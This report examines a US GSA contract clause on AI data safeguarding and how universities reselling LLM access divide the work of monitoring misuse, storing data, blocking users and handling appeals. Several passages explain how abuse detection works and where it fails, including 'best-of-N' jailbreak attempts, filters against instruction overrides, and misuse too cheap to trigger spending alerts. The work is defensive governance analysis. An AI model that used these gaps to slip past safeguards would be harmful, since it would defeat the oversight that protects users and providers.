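GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. It replaced the single "service provider" with four roles: LLM developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. Each role had its own supplementary clause with duties suited to its function, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

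Suppose an agency orders a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. OpenAI trains the model, Microsoft runs it, and a consulting firm writes the chatbot's instructions and connects it to the agency's documents. The prime contractor would have been responsible for all three companies in the same way under the March draft, but under the June draft it would pass different duties to the developer, the operator and the integrator.

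The prime contractor's own duty became lighter. It had to exercise due diligence in selecting and overseeing these companies, and could do so by relying on the flow-down clauses or on written confirmation that the companies had met the requirements. It also had to report any known breach of the clause within 72 hours, and to name every model and every company in the four roles, by default within 120 days of starting work. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) also found that the revised clause had apparently dropped the ban on foreign systems and replaced it with rules against control by foreign governments.

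The revision made other concessions to contractors. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a cap on the cost of removing a failed system and a requirement that GSA give a contractor written warning and time to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause.

### What industry still objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. The most detailed objections from resellers are in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents firms that sell commercial products to the government. The Coalition's main complaint was that GSA wrote the clause as if the contractor owned and ran the model. It said most contractors only integrate or use a model, so they can't guarantee that it is neutral, stop the developer's staff from reading content, or find out whether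 the developer has adapted it to foreign rules.

The Coalition wanted GSA to excuse a contractor whenever a breach resulted from a developer's refusal to change its terms, disclose information or cooperate. The Coalition is right that a reseller can't force OpenAI to do any of this. But the exemption would leave nobody answerable to the agency, since the developer would have no contract with it and the reseller would be excused. It would also reward developers for refusing. A fairer exemption would cover only refusals that the reseller had disclosed before the agency placed its order. The agency could then accept those refusals or buy something else.

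Passing duties down is sometimes impossible. Jenner & Block pointed out that a provider might not know that it was supporting a federal contract. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may have no contract with the reseller. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, called the flow-down duties unworkable for these developers (PSC, 2026). Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

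The Coalition objected that the duty to report "any known non-adherence" within 72 hours would cover trivial paperwork lapses. Contractors already had to report security incidents under several other federal rules, each with its own deadline and contacts, so a single leak could require several overlapping reports. Palantir, a data analysis company that sells to the government, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether.

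### The final clause, in force since October

GSA issued the final text of the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause at once, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. They may also choose to add it to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA scheduled a 6 November update to its Schedule contracts that would include the clause. As of early December, the clause is binding policy, but GSA has yet to complete the formal rulemaking that would make it a permanent regulation, which includes another round of public comment.

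The final text drops the four roles. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model that processes government data. A subcontractor is any supplier in the chain that "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data". This largely follows Nvidia's argument. Under this definition, a developer should have no duties if its model runs entirely on someone else's computers and it never receives the agency's data.

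GSA also accepted the Coalition's point about trivial lapses, and now requires a report only for a "material violation". It limited the clause to purchases of AI, so a contractor that only uses a chatbot internally is normally exempt. It conceded less on responsibility for other companies. The contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors. This is stricter than the June wording, according to Will, but still easier to meet than the March rule, because a contractor can show its efforts even when a subcontractor fails.

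| Duty or right | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering for the companies behind the contractor | Contractor is responsible for their adherence | Contractor must select and oversee them with due diligence | Contractor must use best efforts to vet them and remains responsible for implementing the clause |
| Companies that receive duties | Every "service provider", signed or not | Developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider, each under its own clause | Subcontractors that handle government data and build, deploy or run the model |
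| Reporting a leak | Contractor or service provider, within 72 hours, then daily updates | Contractor, within 72 hours, then daily updates | Contractor, within 72 hours if it involves a material violation |
| Paying to remove the system | Contractor, with no cap, if the model fails the rules on bias | Contractor, up to a cap, after a warning and time to fix the failure | Contractor, up to 25 per cent of the affected order |
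| Suspending use | Government, until the supplier fixes the problem | Government, until the supplier fixes the problem | Government, at any time |

Reactions were better than in August. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, who called the clause a significant improvement that better protects government data. GSA had also removed most of its rules on "unbiased AI principles", which critics considered unworkable. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could use this vague phrase to reject a supplier because they disliked its model's answers.

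### A leak under each version

Suppose an agency pays a reseller $2 million for a year's access to a model that runs on a cloud host's servers. The host leaves a storage folder open, and strangers download prompts in which staff described confidential cases. The host discovers the leak on Monday morning and tells the reseller on Wednesday morning. The agency then spends $800,000 investigating the leak and informing the people affected.

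Under the March draft, the reseller or the host had to notify the contracting officer and file a form with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected incident. GSA did not specify whose discovery started the 72 hours. Since the host also had the duty, the safer reading is that the period began on Monday, which gave the reseller until Thursday morning. The reseller would then have sent daily updates until the problem was solved, and both companies would have kept the logs and other evidence for at least 90 days.

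The June draft required the contractor to report incidents, including those at other companies. Under that draft, the reseller could more plausibly argue that its 72 hours began on Wednesday, when it learned of the leak. The agency might then learn of the leak only on Saturday, five days after the host did. A reseller can prevent this delay by requiring the host to report to it within 24 hours, whatever the government's deadline is.

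None of the versions directly settles who pays the $800,000. Under the March version, the agency would have had a strong claim against the reseller for breach of contract, because the reseller was responsible for the host's failure to protect the data. The reseller could then have tried to recover the money from the host, up to the liability cap in their contract. Under the June version, the reseller could have replied that it had chosen the host carefully and passed on the required duties. The agency would have pointed to the reseller's own duty as contractor to restrict access to the agency's data, and the outcome would have been uncertain. If the reseller won, the agency would have had to bear the loss or sue a host with which it had no contract.

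Both GSA drafts made the contractor liable for the cost of removing a system if the agency ended the contract because the model was biased or untruthful, but a leak did not trigger this liability. Will reports that the final clause limits the contractor's liability for these costs after termination for cause to 25 per cent of the affected order, or $500,000 in this example. That would pay for taking the system out of use, but not for informing the people whose cases leaked.

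The final clause requires the reseller to report the leak within 72 hours if it involves a material violation, which an open folder of confidential prompts almost certainly does. The host counts as a subcontractor because it handles the data. The reseller's position now depends heavily on its records, since it must be able to show flow-down clauses, written confirmations from subcontractors and proof that it vetted them. The developer owes nothing in any version if its model and staff had no part in the leak.

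### What resellers elsewhere could borrow

The clause works partly because GSA buys for the whole federal government. Oslo or GWDG could not expect OpenAI to accept a contract that overrides OpenAI's terms. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, by the consultant Law Zava (2026), advises private buyers to copy the structure of the clause without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power. Much of the clause also suits the contract between a reseller and its customers, where the reseller writes the terms.

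Zava most values the link between notice of a model change and the buyer's ability to test the replacement. The March draft required the contractor to make a reasonable effort to offer the new model alongside the old one, for 30 days with major versions and 15 days with minor ones. It also let the government run its own automated tests throughout the contract. With such a period, a college that uses GPT UiO could check how a new model responds to students in distress, or whether the college's own assistants still follow their instructions, but Oslo's agreement requires only notice within a reasonable time.

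GSA's final clause gives the contractor seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that makes the model more biased, less accurate or less restricted by its safeguards. Oslo's agreement also lacks a rule like this, which would have required Oslo to tell customers when it removed filters. But a school with young pupils needs notice before such a change.

Resellers could also copy the March draft's requirement to give 30 days' notice before adding a new service provider. GWDG's customers would then know in advance if their requests were about to pass through another company. The draft also gave users a channel for reporting operational concerns without classifying them as incidents. A lecturer who notices that a model's medical answers have become worse could use such a channel without proving a security failure.

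The final clause requires contractors to provide guidance and technical tools when compliance depends on how the customer configures the model. This is a sensible division of work for a service on which customers build their own chatbots. The reseller can explain which settings are safe and make them available, and the customer can take responsibility for the settings it chooses.

GSA's definition of a subcontractor is less useful for a university that sells only access to a model. GWDG handles no prompts when it issues keys for Microsoft Foundry, so a definition based only on data handling would give it no duties if it were in the middle of the supply chain. In the American system, a reseller in GWDG's position is usually the prime contractor and has duties because it signed the contract. A European version should likewise bind whoever sells the access, even if the data doesn't pass through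 the seller.

### Misuse, harmful answers and GSA's own platform

GSA wrote the clause mainly to protect the government's data from its suppliers. It does much less to protect other people from what government staff do with a model. An official who uses a chatbot to draft threats or rank benefit claimants unfairly may cause serious harm even if every supplier complies with the clause.

Such conduct might still count as an incident. Both drafts took their definition of an incident from a 2014 federal law on information security. That definition includes violations of "acceptable use policies", which, read literally, covers an employee who breaks the agency's rules on AI. But the Coalition read it as a definition of ordinary cybersecurity events and asked GSA for separate criteria for AI incidents. Without them, a contractor could not be sure whether to report a model that regularly gave dangerous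 advice but had not had a security breach.

A contractor would also rarely discover misuse. The June draft called for automated processing without human review of content during normal operations. The Coalition asked whether this barred a developer's staff from reading suspicious prompts to monitor for abuse, or allowed it under certain conditions. The restriction protects confidential government work, and most agencies would want it. But it may leave the agency as the only party free to read what its employees write, and the March draft did not require the agency to do so.

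In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to request the acceptable use policy and technical documentation when they buy a model, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). Agencies should therefore at least know what the developers forbid. An agency could turn that policy into rules for its staff and name an office to enforce them. The developer's policy alone is a weak basis for such rules, because GSA's clause takes precedence wherever the two conflict.

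The duties in the clause also stop at GSA when GSA runs the platform. If another agency's prompts leaked from a USAi supplier, the supplier would report to the contracting officer, who would probably work for GSA. The drafts also required the supplier to notify any other contacts the government had given it, but did not require GSA to warn the affected agency. GSA could solve this by listing a contact at every agency that uses the platform.

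## Monitoring use when each party sees only part of it

An organisation can act only on misuse it notices. In a resale chain, one organisation may know the user's name, another may have the text of their conversations with the model, and a third may see only the bill. A pattern that would be obvious to anyone with all this information can go unnoticed for weeks.

### One question, from login to answer

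Suppose a student at Østfold asks GPT UiO how to break into a neighbour's wifi network, and the request runs through Oslo's agreement with Microsoft. The student logs in through Feide, which Sikt runs, so Sikt's system registers the login but doesn't receive the question. Oslo receives both the question and the student's identity. Under the University of Oslo's service agreement, the university logs the time of each request, the IP address and details of the device, including its name, operating system and browser. It stores the conversation in Norway and gives none of the account or log data to its suppliers.

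Oslo's software then sends the text to Azure under Oslo's account. Microsoft scans the question and the answer, but it does not receive the student's name unless the student typed it. OpenAI receives neither the question nor the answer, because Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers and does not share prompts or answers with OpenAI.

| Party | Who is asking | Text | Cost | Safety flags |
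|---|---|---|---|---|
| Østfold, customer institution | Knows its students, but not which of them is asking | None in normal use | Its own total, on Oslo's invoice | Only what Oslo passes on |
| Oslo, which runs the gateway | Name, IP address and device | Question and answer, which it stores | Usage on its account, and per user if it keeps count | Blocked requests and Microsoft's emails |
| Microsoft, cloud host | Oslo's account, plus a pseudonym if Oslo sends one | Question and answer | Usage on Oslo's account | Creates them |
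| OpenAI, developer | Nobody | None | No individual usage | None that Microsoft describes |

Only Oslo has both the user's name and the text of their conversations. It could notice a student who asks about wifi passwords every evening, but the agreement does not require it to look. The agreement even discourages looking, because it treats access by Oslo's employees as a security failure unless they need the information for their work for the customer.

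The developer sees much more when a programmer uses Claude Code with a key from GWDG. These requests also go to Microsoft Foundry, but Anthropic processes the prompts and answers instead of Microsoft. Anthropic therefore has the text, and it can tell that the customer is GWDG because Microsoft gives it the customer's contact details and usage volume. GWDG knows who holds the key and what it costs, and the programmer's institute gets the bill. If the programmer switches to Codex, which uses OpenAI's models, Microsoft does the monitoring instead of Anthropic, and OpenAI gets no text.

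Microsoft has since added an option to run Claude on Azure's own servers, but Anthropic still operates the model. Anthropic's automatic safeguards can flag text for its staff to review, so some text can leave Azure (InfoQ, *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry*, 2026).

### How the cloud hosts look for misuse

For OpenAI's models in Foundry, Microsoft starts with classifiers, programs that recognise harmful content and rate its severity. It then checks how often harmful content appears across a customer's requests, how serious it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional, for example because someone keeps trying to get around the safeguards. Microsoft may sample suspicious text for review. By default, another AI model reviews it and stores nothing. A Microsoft employee reads the text only if the automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low. If the review confirms abuse,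 Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access.

Microsoft employees need a manager's approval each time they open flagged text, and they work in the European Economic Area (EEA) if the customer's model runs there. Microsoft keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days for this purpose, according to *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a reply on Microsoft's help forum.

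A customer with confidential data can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which ends the storage and the human review. According to advice on Microsoft Q&A, this typically requires a managed enterprise contract. Automated scanning may continue, and if it finds severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again. The account holder can check whether the exemption is active by looking at the technical description of its Foundry resource, which lists "ContentLogging" as "false" if it is. A college that buys from Oslo can't see this description, but it can ask Oslo for a copy.

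On Amazon Bedrock, data retention rules depend on the model. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, does not keep text from older Claude models such as Opus 4.8. For OpenAI's commercial models, it keeps requests flagged by its classifiers for up to 30 days. For Claude Fable, it keeps everything for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A user who picks a newer model from a menu may lose a privacy protection without noticing.

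The account holder has to agree to human review before it can use Fable. AWS's *Data retention* explains that it can agree for a whole region or, through one of Bedrock's two interfaces, for a single project. A reseller could give each customer institution its own project, so that a medical school could refuse the review while an engineering college accepted it.

These arrangements change quickly. When Fable 5 came out in June, Bedrock customers had to let Anthropic receive their prompts and answers, keep them for 30 days and have people review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS now does the review itself and shares no text with Anthropic. A reseller's privacy notice written in June would be out of date by December.

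What Google Cloud logs depends on the model and the customer's contract. For most of Google's own models, it logs prompts only after its classifiers detect something suspicious, and can keep them for up to 90 days. By default, this logging applies to customers who accepted the standard online terms but not to those with a negotiated master agreement. For models that Google labels "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, it logs all prompts and answers and keeps them for up to 30 days.

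| | Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI's models | Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable | Google's cloud, Claude Fable |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the host scans | All prompts and answers, plus patterns of use | All prompts and answers, some of it after the event | All prompts and answers |
| What it keeps | Text for possible human review, up to 30 days | Everything, up to 30 days | Everything, up to 30 days |
| Who may read it | Authorised Microsoft employees, if automated review is not enough | AWS employees, if classifiers flag it | Authorised Google employees, if classifiers flag it |
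| How to get an exemption | Apply to Microsoft for modified monitoring | Qualify for Anthropic's safeguards programme, through AWS | Ask Google; the developer must approve |
| What reaches the developer | No prompts or answers | No prompts or answers | Customers must enable sharing with Anthropic for Fable 5 |

The last cell is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements can be true if Anthropic's software analyses the data there. Google does say that developers run automated tools on the logs. A reseller should get Google's written confirmation before it promises its customers that Anthropic receives nothing.

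AWS emails questions about suspected abuse to the address on the account and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. If that address belongs to an employee who has left, dozens of institutions could lose access to a model because nobody answered a question about one user.

### Why Anthropic wants to keep the text

Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its Fable and Mythos models on every platform, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In a "best-of-N" attack, for example, someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. A system that checks each prompt and immediately deletes it would treat these as several hundred unrelated failures and might miss the one success.

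By default, Anthropic's employees can't read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

Many companies disliked the rule, so Anthropic designed an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can store the text in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software searches the text for signs of serious misuse, and the flags go to the customer's staff. Until the programme is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without retention. On Bedrock, this exemption ends on 31 December 2026.

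Resellers may not qualify for the temporary exemption, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits it to customers' "own internal business applications", which hardly describes a chat service for other universities. Providers of products built on Claude can extend the exemption to their own business customers, but only on terms agreed with Anthropic.

A reseller that joined the programme would take on new work. GWDG currently receives no prompts from the programmers who use its Foundry keys. If it held the account's logs, it would store text from employees of many other institutes and receive every warning about them. It would need staff to read those warnings and a rule for when to tell the employee's institute.

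OpenAI is testing a similar system called Private Safety Processing. The text stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with keys the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* objects that software written by the developer still has to unlock and read the text, and that neither company had explained how this works or published an independent audit by September. The objection is fair, but the alternatives are also weak, because the developer would either store the text itself or have little chance of spotting an attack spread over several days.

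### What Oslo and GWDG tell their customers

The University of Oslo's service agreement assures customers that Microsoft does not store their content permanently and processes it only temporarily, while it handles the question and the answer. The first part is compatible with Microsoft's monitoring, which can store content for 30 days. The second part is accurate only if Microsoft has exempted Oslo from storage for human review, and the agreement mentions no such exemption. A customer should ask to see the "ContentLogging" entry, which would show the exemption. If it is missing, Oslo should correct its assurance, because colleges rely on it when they write their own privacy notices.

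GWDG warns of a different kind of storage in the Responses API, the interface through which its Foundry users reach OpenAI's models. The interface can store a conversation so that a program doesn't have to resend it, and by default it keeps the answers for 30 days. It can also keep the opening part of repeated prompts for up to 24 hours to make later requests faster. Microsoft stores the conversation data in the Azure account of its customer, GWDG, which can delete it. Text that bypasses GWDG's software may therefore still end up in GWDG's account.

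This storage is for convenience and is separate from storage for abuse monitoring, though both usually last 30 days. Turning off one does not turn off the other. AWS also warns that, with its version of the interface, some models still keep the text for safety review after a customer turns off response storage. If a privacy notice promises only "30 days" or "no storage", users can't tell which kind of storage it means.

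Oslo's agreement also bars personal data from leaving the EEA without the customer's written consent. InfoQ reported in July that Claude in Foundry had no European data zone, so Anthropic could process a request in the United States even if it was sent to a Swedish address. If that is still the case, Oslo would need consent from every customer before adding Claude to GPT UiO through Foundry.

### Privacy, academic freedom and repeat offenders

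The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which also applies in Norway, requires organisations to use personal data only for specified purposes and to collect no more than they need. It gives the main responsibility to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For GPT UiO, the controller is the customer institution, and Oslo is a processor acting on its behalf. Oslo therefore can't decide on its own to search Østfold students' conversations for misuse. Østfold would have to ask for the search, have a legal basis for it and inform its students.

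Universities also have to protect academic freedom. A doctoral student who systematically studies extremist propaganda may send hundreds of prompts full of hate speech. Microsoft's system gives higher scores to frequent, severe and apparently deliberate behaviour, so this student could score higher than someone who asks a single serious question about poison. Microsoft can't know that the student's project is approved, and the student may avoid the topic if they think their university is reading their prompts. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI tests with secret questions, had a related worry and declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions. An exam office has the same reason to hesitate before drafting questions with AI.

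Pseudonyms are a partial solution. The reseller gives each user a code, sends it with every request, and keeps the list that links codes to names. Suppose Microsoft flags 200 requests on Oslo's account in one month. It needs the codes to tell whether 200 curious students each sent one request or one student sent them all, and it can do this without learning anyone's name.

An organisation can send the developer a code that distinguishes each user, which OpenAI calls a safety identifier. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends sending one but doesn't require it. If the organisation does, OpenAI can restrict one user where it might otherwise restrict the whole organisation. Anthropic also makes the code optional. If a customer of the aggregator OpenRouter sends no codes, all of its requests reach the developer under one shared identity, and one person's violation can affect everyone on the account.

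Both developers advise customers to create the code by hashing, a calculation that turns an email address into a string of characters and can't be reversed. But university email addresses follow a pattern and are often public, so anyone with a staff list could hash every address and see which one matches a code. A random code, or a hash that includes a secret key, avoids this problem.

Oslo would also have to check its own contract before sending such codes. Under that contract, information about users' accounts stays with Oslo. A code that Oslo can trace back to a person is still personal data under the regulation, and customers could reasonably argue that the contract term covers it.

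Pseudonyms also make it harder to spot repeat offenders who use more than one service. An employee at OsloMet can use both GPT UiO and Sikt AI, and each reseller would give that person a different code. The companies behind the models would then see one repeat offender as two people, each with only some of the violations. A common code for all services would solve this, but it would also let a company follow one person's use of AI through their whole career. It would be better for each reseller to report serious cases to OsloMet, which can connect them because it knows its own staff.

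Microsoft also offers a dashboard that lets the reseller do more of the monitoring itself. As Microsoft described it in 2025, the dashboard shows how many requests the filters block and in which categories. If the reseller sends random user codes and sets up a database, the dashboard also gives each potentially abusive user a score between 0 and 1. The results stay in the reseller's database, and Microsoft advises customers to confirm suspected abuse with other evidence before restricting anyone. For a service like GPT UiO, this is probably the best compromise at present, because no one has to routinely read conversations and the reseller, which receives the scores, can identify the users.

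### Oslo's content filters

In late 2023, the University of Oslo removed many of GPT UiO's content filters and ended the one-minute lockout that followed a blocked request. A user who triggers one of the remaining filters now gets a message that the service can't complete the request, and can immediately try something else.

The one-minute lockout after each blocked request was crude, but it slowed repeated attempts. Someone trying 300 versions of a forbidden request would have needed about five hours. Without the lockout, they would have needed only the time it takes to paste 300 messages. The lockout was also unfair to researchers, since a historian whose legitimate work triggered the filter 20 times in an afternoon lost 20 minutes. Oslo could have kept most of the benefit by counting blocked requests and having someone review an account only after an unusual number of them.

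Oslo's announcement does not list the filters it removed, and the service has since moved to newer models. Microsoft now applies default filters to OpenAI's language models in Foundry. Microsoft says they cover hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material and attempts to override the model's instructions. The account holder sets the filters separately for each model it installs, so the 2023 changes do not automatically carry over. A customer has to ask which settings apply, because the current models may be stricter than the ones Oslo's users had in 2024 if Oslo has not adjusted their filters.

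Microsoft runs abuse monitoring separately from content filtering, so removing a filter doesn't exempt anyone from monitoring. A researcher might get a full answer to a question about extremist recruitment, and the exchange could still raise the abuse score of Oslo's account. Looser filters can therefore make a suspension more likely, because they let through more harmful text for Microsoft to count. A university that wants its researchers to work freely on such topics should also consider a separate Azure account for approved projects. Microsoft would then have a clear explanation for the traffic, and a misunderstanding would be less likely to affect other users.

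Using fewer filters also gives Oslo less information about its users, because Microsoft's dashboard identifies potentially abusive users by their blocked requests. The dashboard's overall statistics do include content that the filters flag without blocking. Oslo could use those statistics to watch for trends, but not to identify individual users.

### What a gateway recorded in practice

The Fontys pilot shows that a university can monitor use without keeping any text. Huijts and Suilen could follow spending by user and model in real time, and used dashboards to spot unusual peaks. For models on Fontys's own computers, the gateway logged only times and the amount of text.

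Fontys did much of its checking before it gave anyone direct access. Students who wanted a key for their own programs had to show they had first experimented with a local model, describe their project, estimate their usage and get a supervisor's approval. The technical team usually decided within two working days and rejected some requests, including ones that amounted to "please unlock GPT-5". Each successful applicant got $10 and could ask for another $10 once, and only one project needed more. The chat service had a $500 monthly limit for the whole institution, less than $2 per user, and never reached it.

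Huijts and Suilen report that the platform ran reliably and had no privacy incidents, but this is weak evidence that the monitoring worked. They designed the platform, ran it and wrote the evaluation, and they give no figures for misuse, either found or missed. The gateway could not have detected a student who used a few cents' worth of text to write threats. The platform also had no formal process for reporting incidents, so a user who noticed a problem may not have known whom to tell. Nobody was assigned to check suppliers' terms regularly, which caused no trouble only because the terms didn't change during those six months.

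Fontys chose not to log the text. According to Frank, the same product offers prompt filtering and comprehensive logs, so another university could use it to monitor far more closely. The University of Birmingham made a similar choice for its gateway, which gives staff and students access to models in Microsoft Foundry. According to the university's *Build It and They Will… Build It?*, the gateway keeps no record of earlier exchanges, so that the university does not have to store sensitive data, and relies on approvals and limits on the number of requests. Neither design prevents the cloud host from scanning the text, which leaves that part of the monitoring to a company that doesn't know the university's users.

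### Spending as a warning sign

Cost is the only information that nearly every party in the chain receives, and they can't tell from it what a user wrote. A sudden rise can mean that a program is stuck in a loop, a research group has started a large project, or someone has stolen an API key.

GWDG emails programmers who use its Foundry keys when they reach 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of their budget, but the key continues to work after the last warning. GWDG explains that providers do not always offer hard cost limits. Users can create separate keys with lower limits for Chat AI, but not yet for this service.

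Suppose a researcher has a budget of €400 a month and accidentally publishes the key with some code. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, before the researcher has spent anything, a stranger finds it and starts using €50 worth of Claude an hour. If GWDG's emails go out without delay, this happens:

| Time | Spent | What the researcher receives |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 8 p.m. | €100 | Email at 25 per cent |
| Friday, 10 p.m. | €200 | Email at 50 per cent |
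| Saturday, midnight | €300 | Email at 75 per cent |
| Saturday, 2 a.m. | €400 | Email at 100 per cent |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | €3,150 | Nothing new; the researcher opens the mailbox |

The emails correctly signalled a problem, since nobody normally uses a month's budget in eight hours. But they went to a person who was asleep or away, and the employer would learn of the cost from its monthly bill. At a similar rate of spending, a stolen key at Fontys with $10 on it would have stopped working after 12 minutes.

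GWDG could reduce the loss even without hard limits from its providers. It could send the warnings to a second person at the institute and to its own staff, and disable a key automatically when its owner spends more in a few hours than in a normal month. Automatic disabling would sometimes interrupt a legitimate experiment, so researchers would need a way to announce one in advance. GWDG also learns of costs with some delay, so a fast thief could exceed any such limit before GWDG noticed.

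Spending alerts do little against cheap misuse. According to InfoQ, the introductory price for text written by Claude Sonnet 5 is $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words). At that price, a thousand phishing emails of 500 tokens each would cost about $5, far too little to trigger the first warning on a €400 budget. Detecting them would take a classifier that reads the text or a complaint from a recipient. Anthropic has seen people misuse credentials stolen from companies, and it considers such theft hard to detect without monitoring the traffic itself. Only Anthropic can monitor the traffic of GWDG's Claude users, and it would then need GWDG to identify the key's owner.

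## Stopping misuse without cutting off everyone

When a supplier warns of misuse, it usually identifies an account, which in a resale chain may be shared by thousands of people. The reseller has to find the person responsible and stop them before the supplier cuts off everyone on the account. The reseller often has to act before it knows whether anyone did anything wrong, because a security student's homework can look much like preparation for an attack.

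### From a warning to an appeal

Suppose Microsoft emails Oslo that someone on Oslo's account keeps asking GPT UiO for help with malware. Oslo has to match the flagged requests to a person. This takes minutes if Oslo sends Microsoft a code for each user and Microsoft quotes that code in its warning. Without codes, Oslo needs its customers' agreement to search the conversations of everyone who was online at the time.

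Oslo should copy the records of the case before it warns the user or closes the account, because Microsoft keeps flagged text for 30 days at most and a user who gets a warning may start deleting conversations. OpenAI asks customers who contest a block for the exact safety message, the model and product, the date, time and time zone, the request ID, the organisation ID and a short description of the task. A reseller should keep all of these whichever supplier it uses. A gateway that logs only users and costs may not have the message or the request ID.

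Oslo can then suspend the student. The suspension should be temporary at first and cover every service the reseller provides to the student, since someone locked out of a chat website may still have a working API key. For a single odd question, a message to the user is probably enough.

Oslo should tell the student's college the same day. The college can quickly find out whether the student is taking a course in malware analysis, which Oslo cannot know, and it has to decide on any punishment. Meanwhile, Oslo can tell Microsoft, without naming the student, that it has found and blocked the user and that the college is investigating. If Microsoft has already restricted the account, Oslo has to ask for a review because it holds the contract.

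Other ways of buying access divide these steps differently:

| Step | GPT UiO on Oslo's Azure account | Claude Code with a GWDG key | Claude Enterprise through GWDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the user | Oslo | GWDG, if only one person uses the key | Anthropic sees the account; the institute knows the person |
| Preserve the text | Oslo; Microsoft for up to 30 days | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Block one user | Oslo | GWDG, by disabling the key | Anthropic, or whoever administers the accounts |
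| Investigate and discipline | The student's college | The programmer's institute | The user's institute |
| Appeal | Oslo | GWDG | The user or the institute |

GWDG can disable a programmer's key within minutes, but it can't read what the programmer wrote. If they deny any misuse, GWDG has to ask its suppliers for evidence, or the institute has to examine the programmer's computer.

### When the supplier can only block the shared account

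Under its rules for organisations that buy from it directly, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to models with extra cybersecurity safeguards when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a customer sends no user codes, its whole organisation may lose access to them.

OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. Suppose a reseller buys directly from OpenAI for 40 colleges and sends no codes to distinguish individual users. One student's requests trigger a warning, which arrives just after the reseller's office has closed for Christmas. If the requests continue and nobody opens the email, all 40 colleges could lose GPT-5 a week later.

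Blocking one person is also hard to reverse. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it rejects all future GPT-5 requests under that person's code, and it cannot currently lift such a block. If the college clears the student, the reseller has to issue a new code. To OpenAI, that would look just like a banned user opening a second account, which it tells customers to prevent. The reseller should therefore explain the case to OpenAI before issuing the new code and keep the college's decision in writing. It also needs a way to change a code, which is difficult if it calculates codes from email addresses alone.

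An organisation can lose its access after repeated violations even if it uses codes, so a reseller can't leave enforcement to OpenAI. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests sending a code for the session. A public reseller should avoid this, because someone whose session is blocked can start another.

Some aggregators can pass the codes on. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs an aggregator, and its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how customers can send OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a code for each end user. An institution that buys from an aggregator should check that the aggregator offers this function and that the institution's own gateway uses it.

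If the supplier has already blocked the shared account, the reseller still has to find and block the user responsible, because the supplier will want to know that the misuse has stopped. Meanwhile, the reseller can move everyone else to another supplier.

### How often bans are wrong

In April 2026, Anthropic's automated safeguards mistakenly suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Employees lost access to important workflows and data, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). Anthropic later restored the accounts. Tom's Hardware reported that the only apparent explanation was a false positive, and that Belo complained it could appeal only through a Google form.

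Belo's accounts all belonged to one company. If Anthropic made the same mistake with a reseller, people at dozens of institutions would lose access, and most of those institutions would have no contract with Anthropic under which to complain. To reach Anthropic's appeal form, a banned user must log in at claude.ai with the banned account. A student who uses Claude through a university's gateway has no such account, so the reseller has to appeal. The reseller should agree on a contact at Anthropic in advance.

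Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 690,000 in the first half of 2025. It received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11 per cent of the number of appeals. In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3 per cent.

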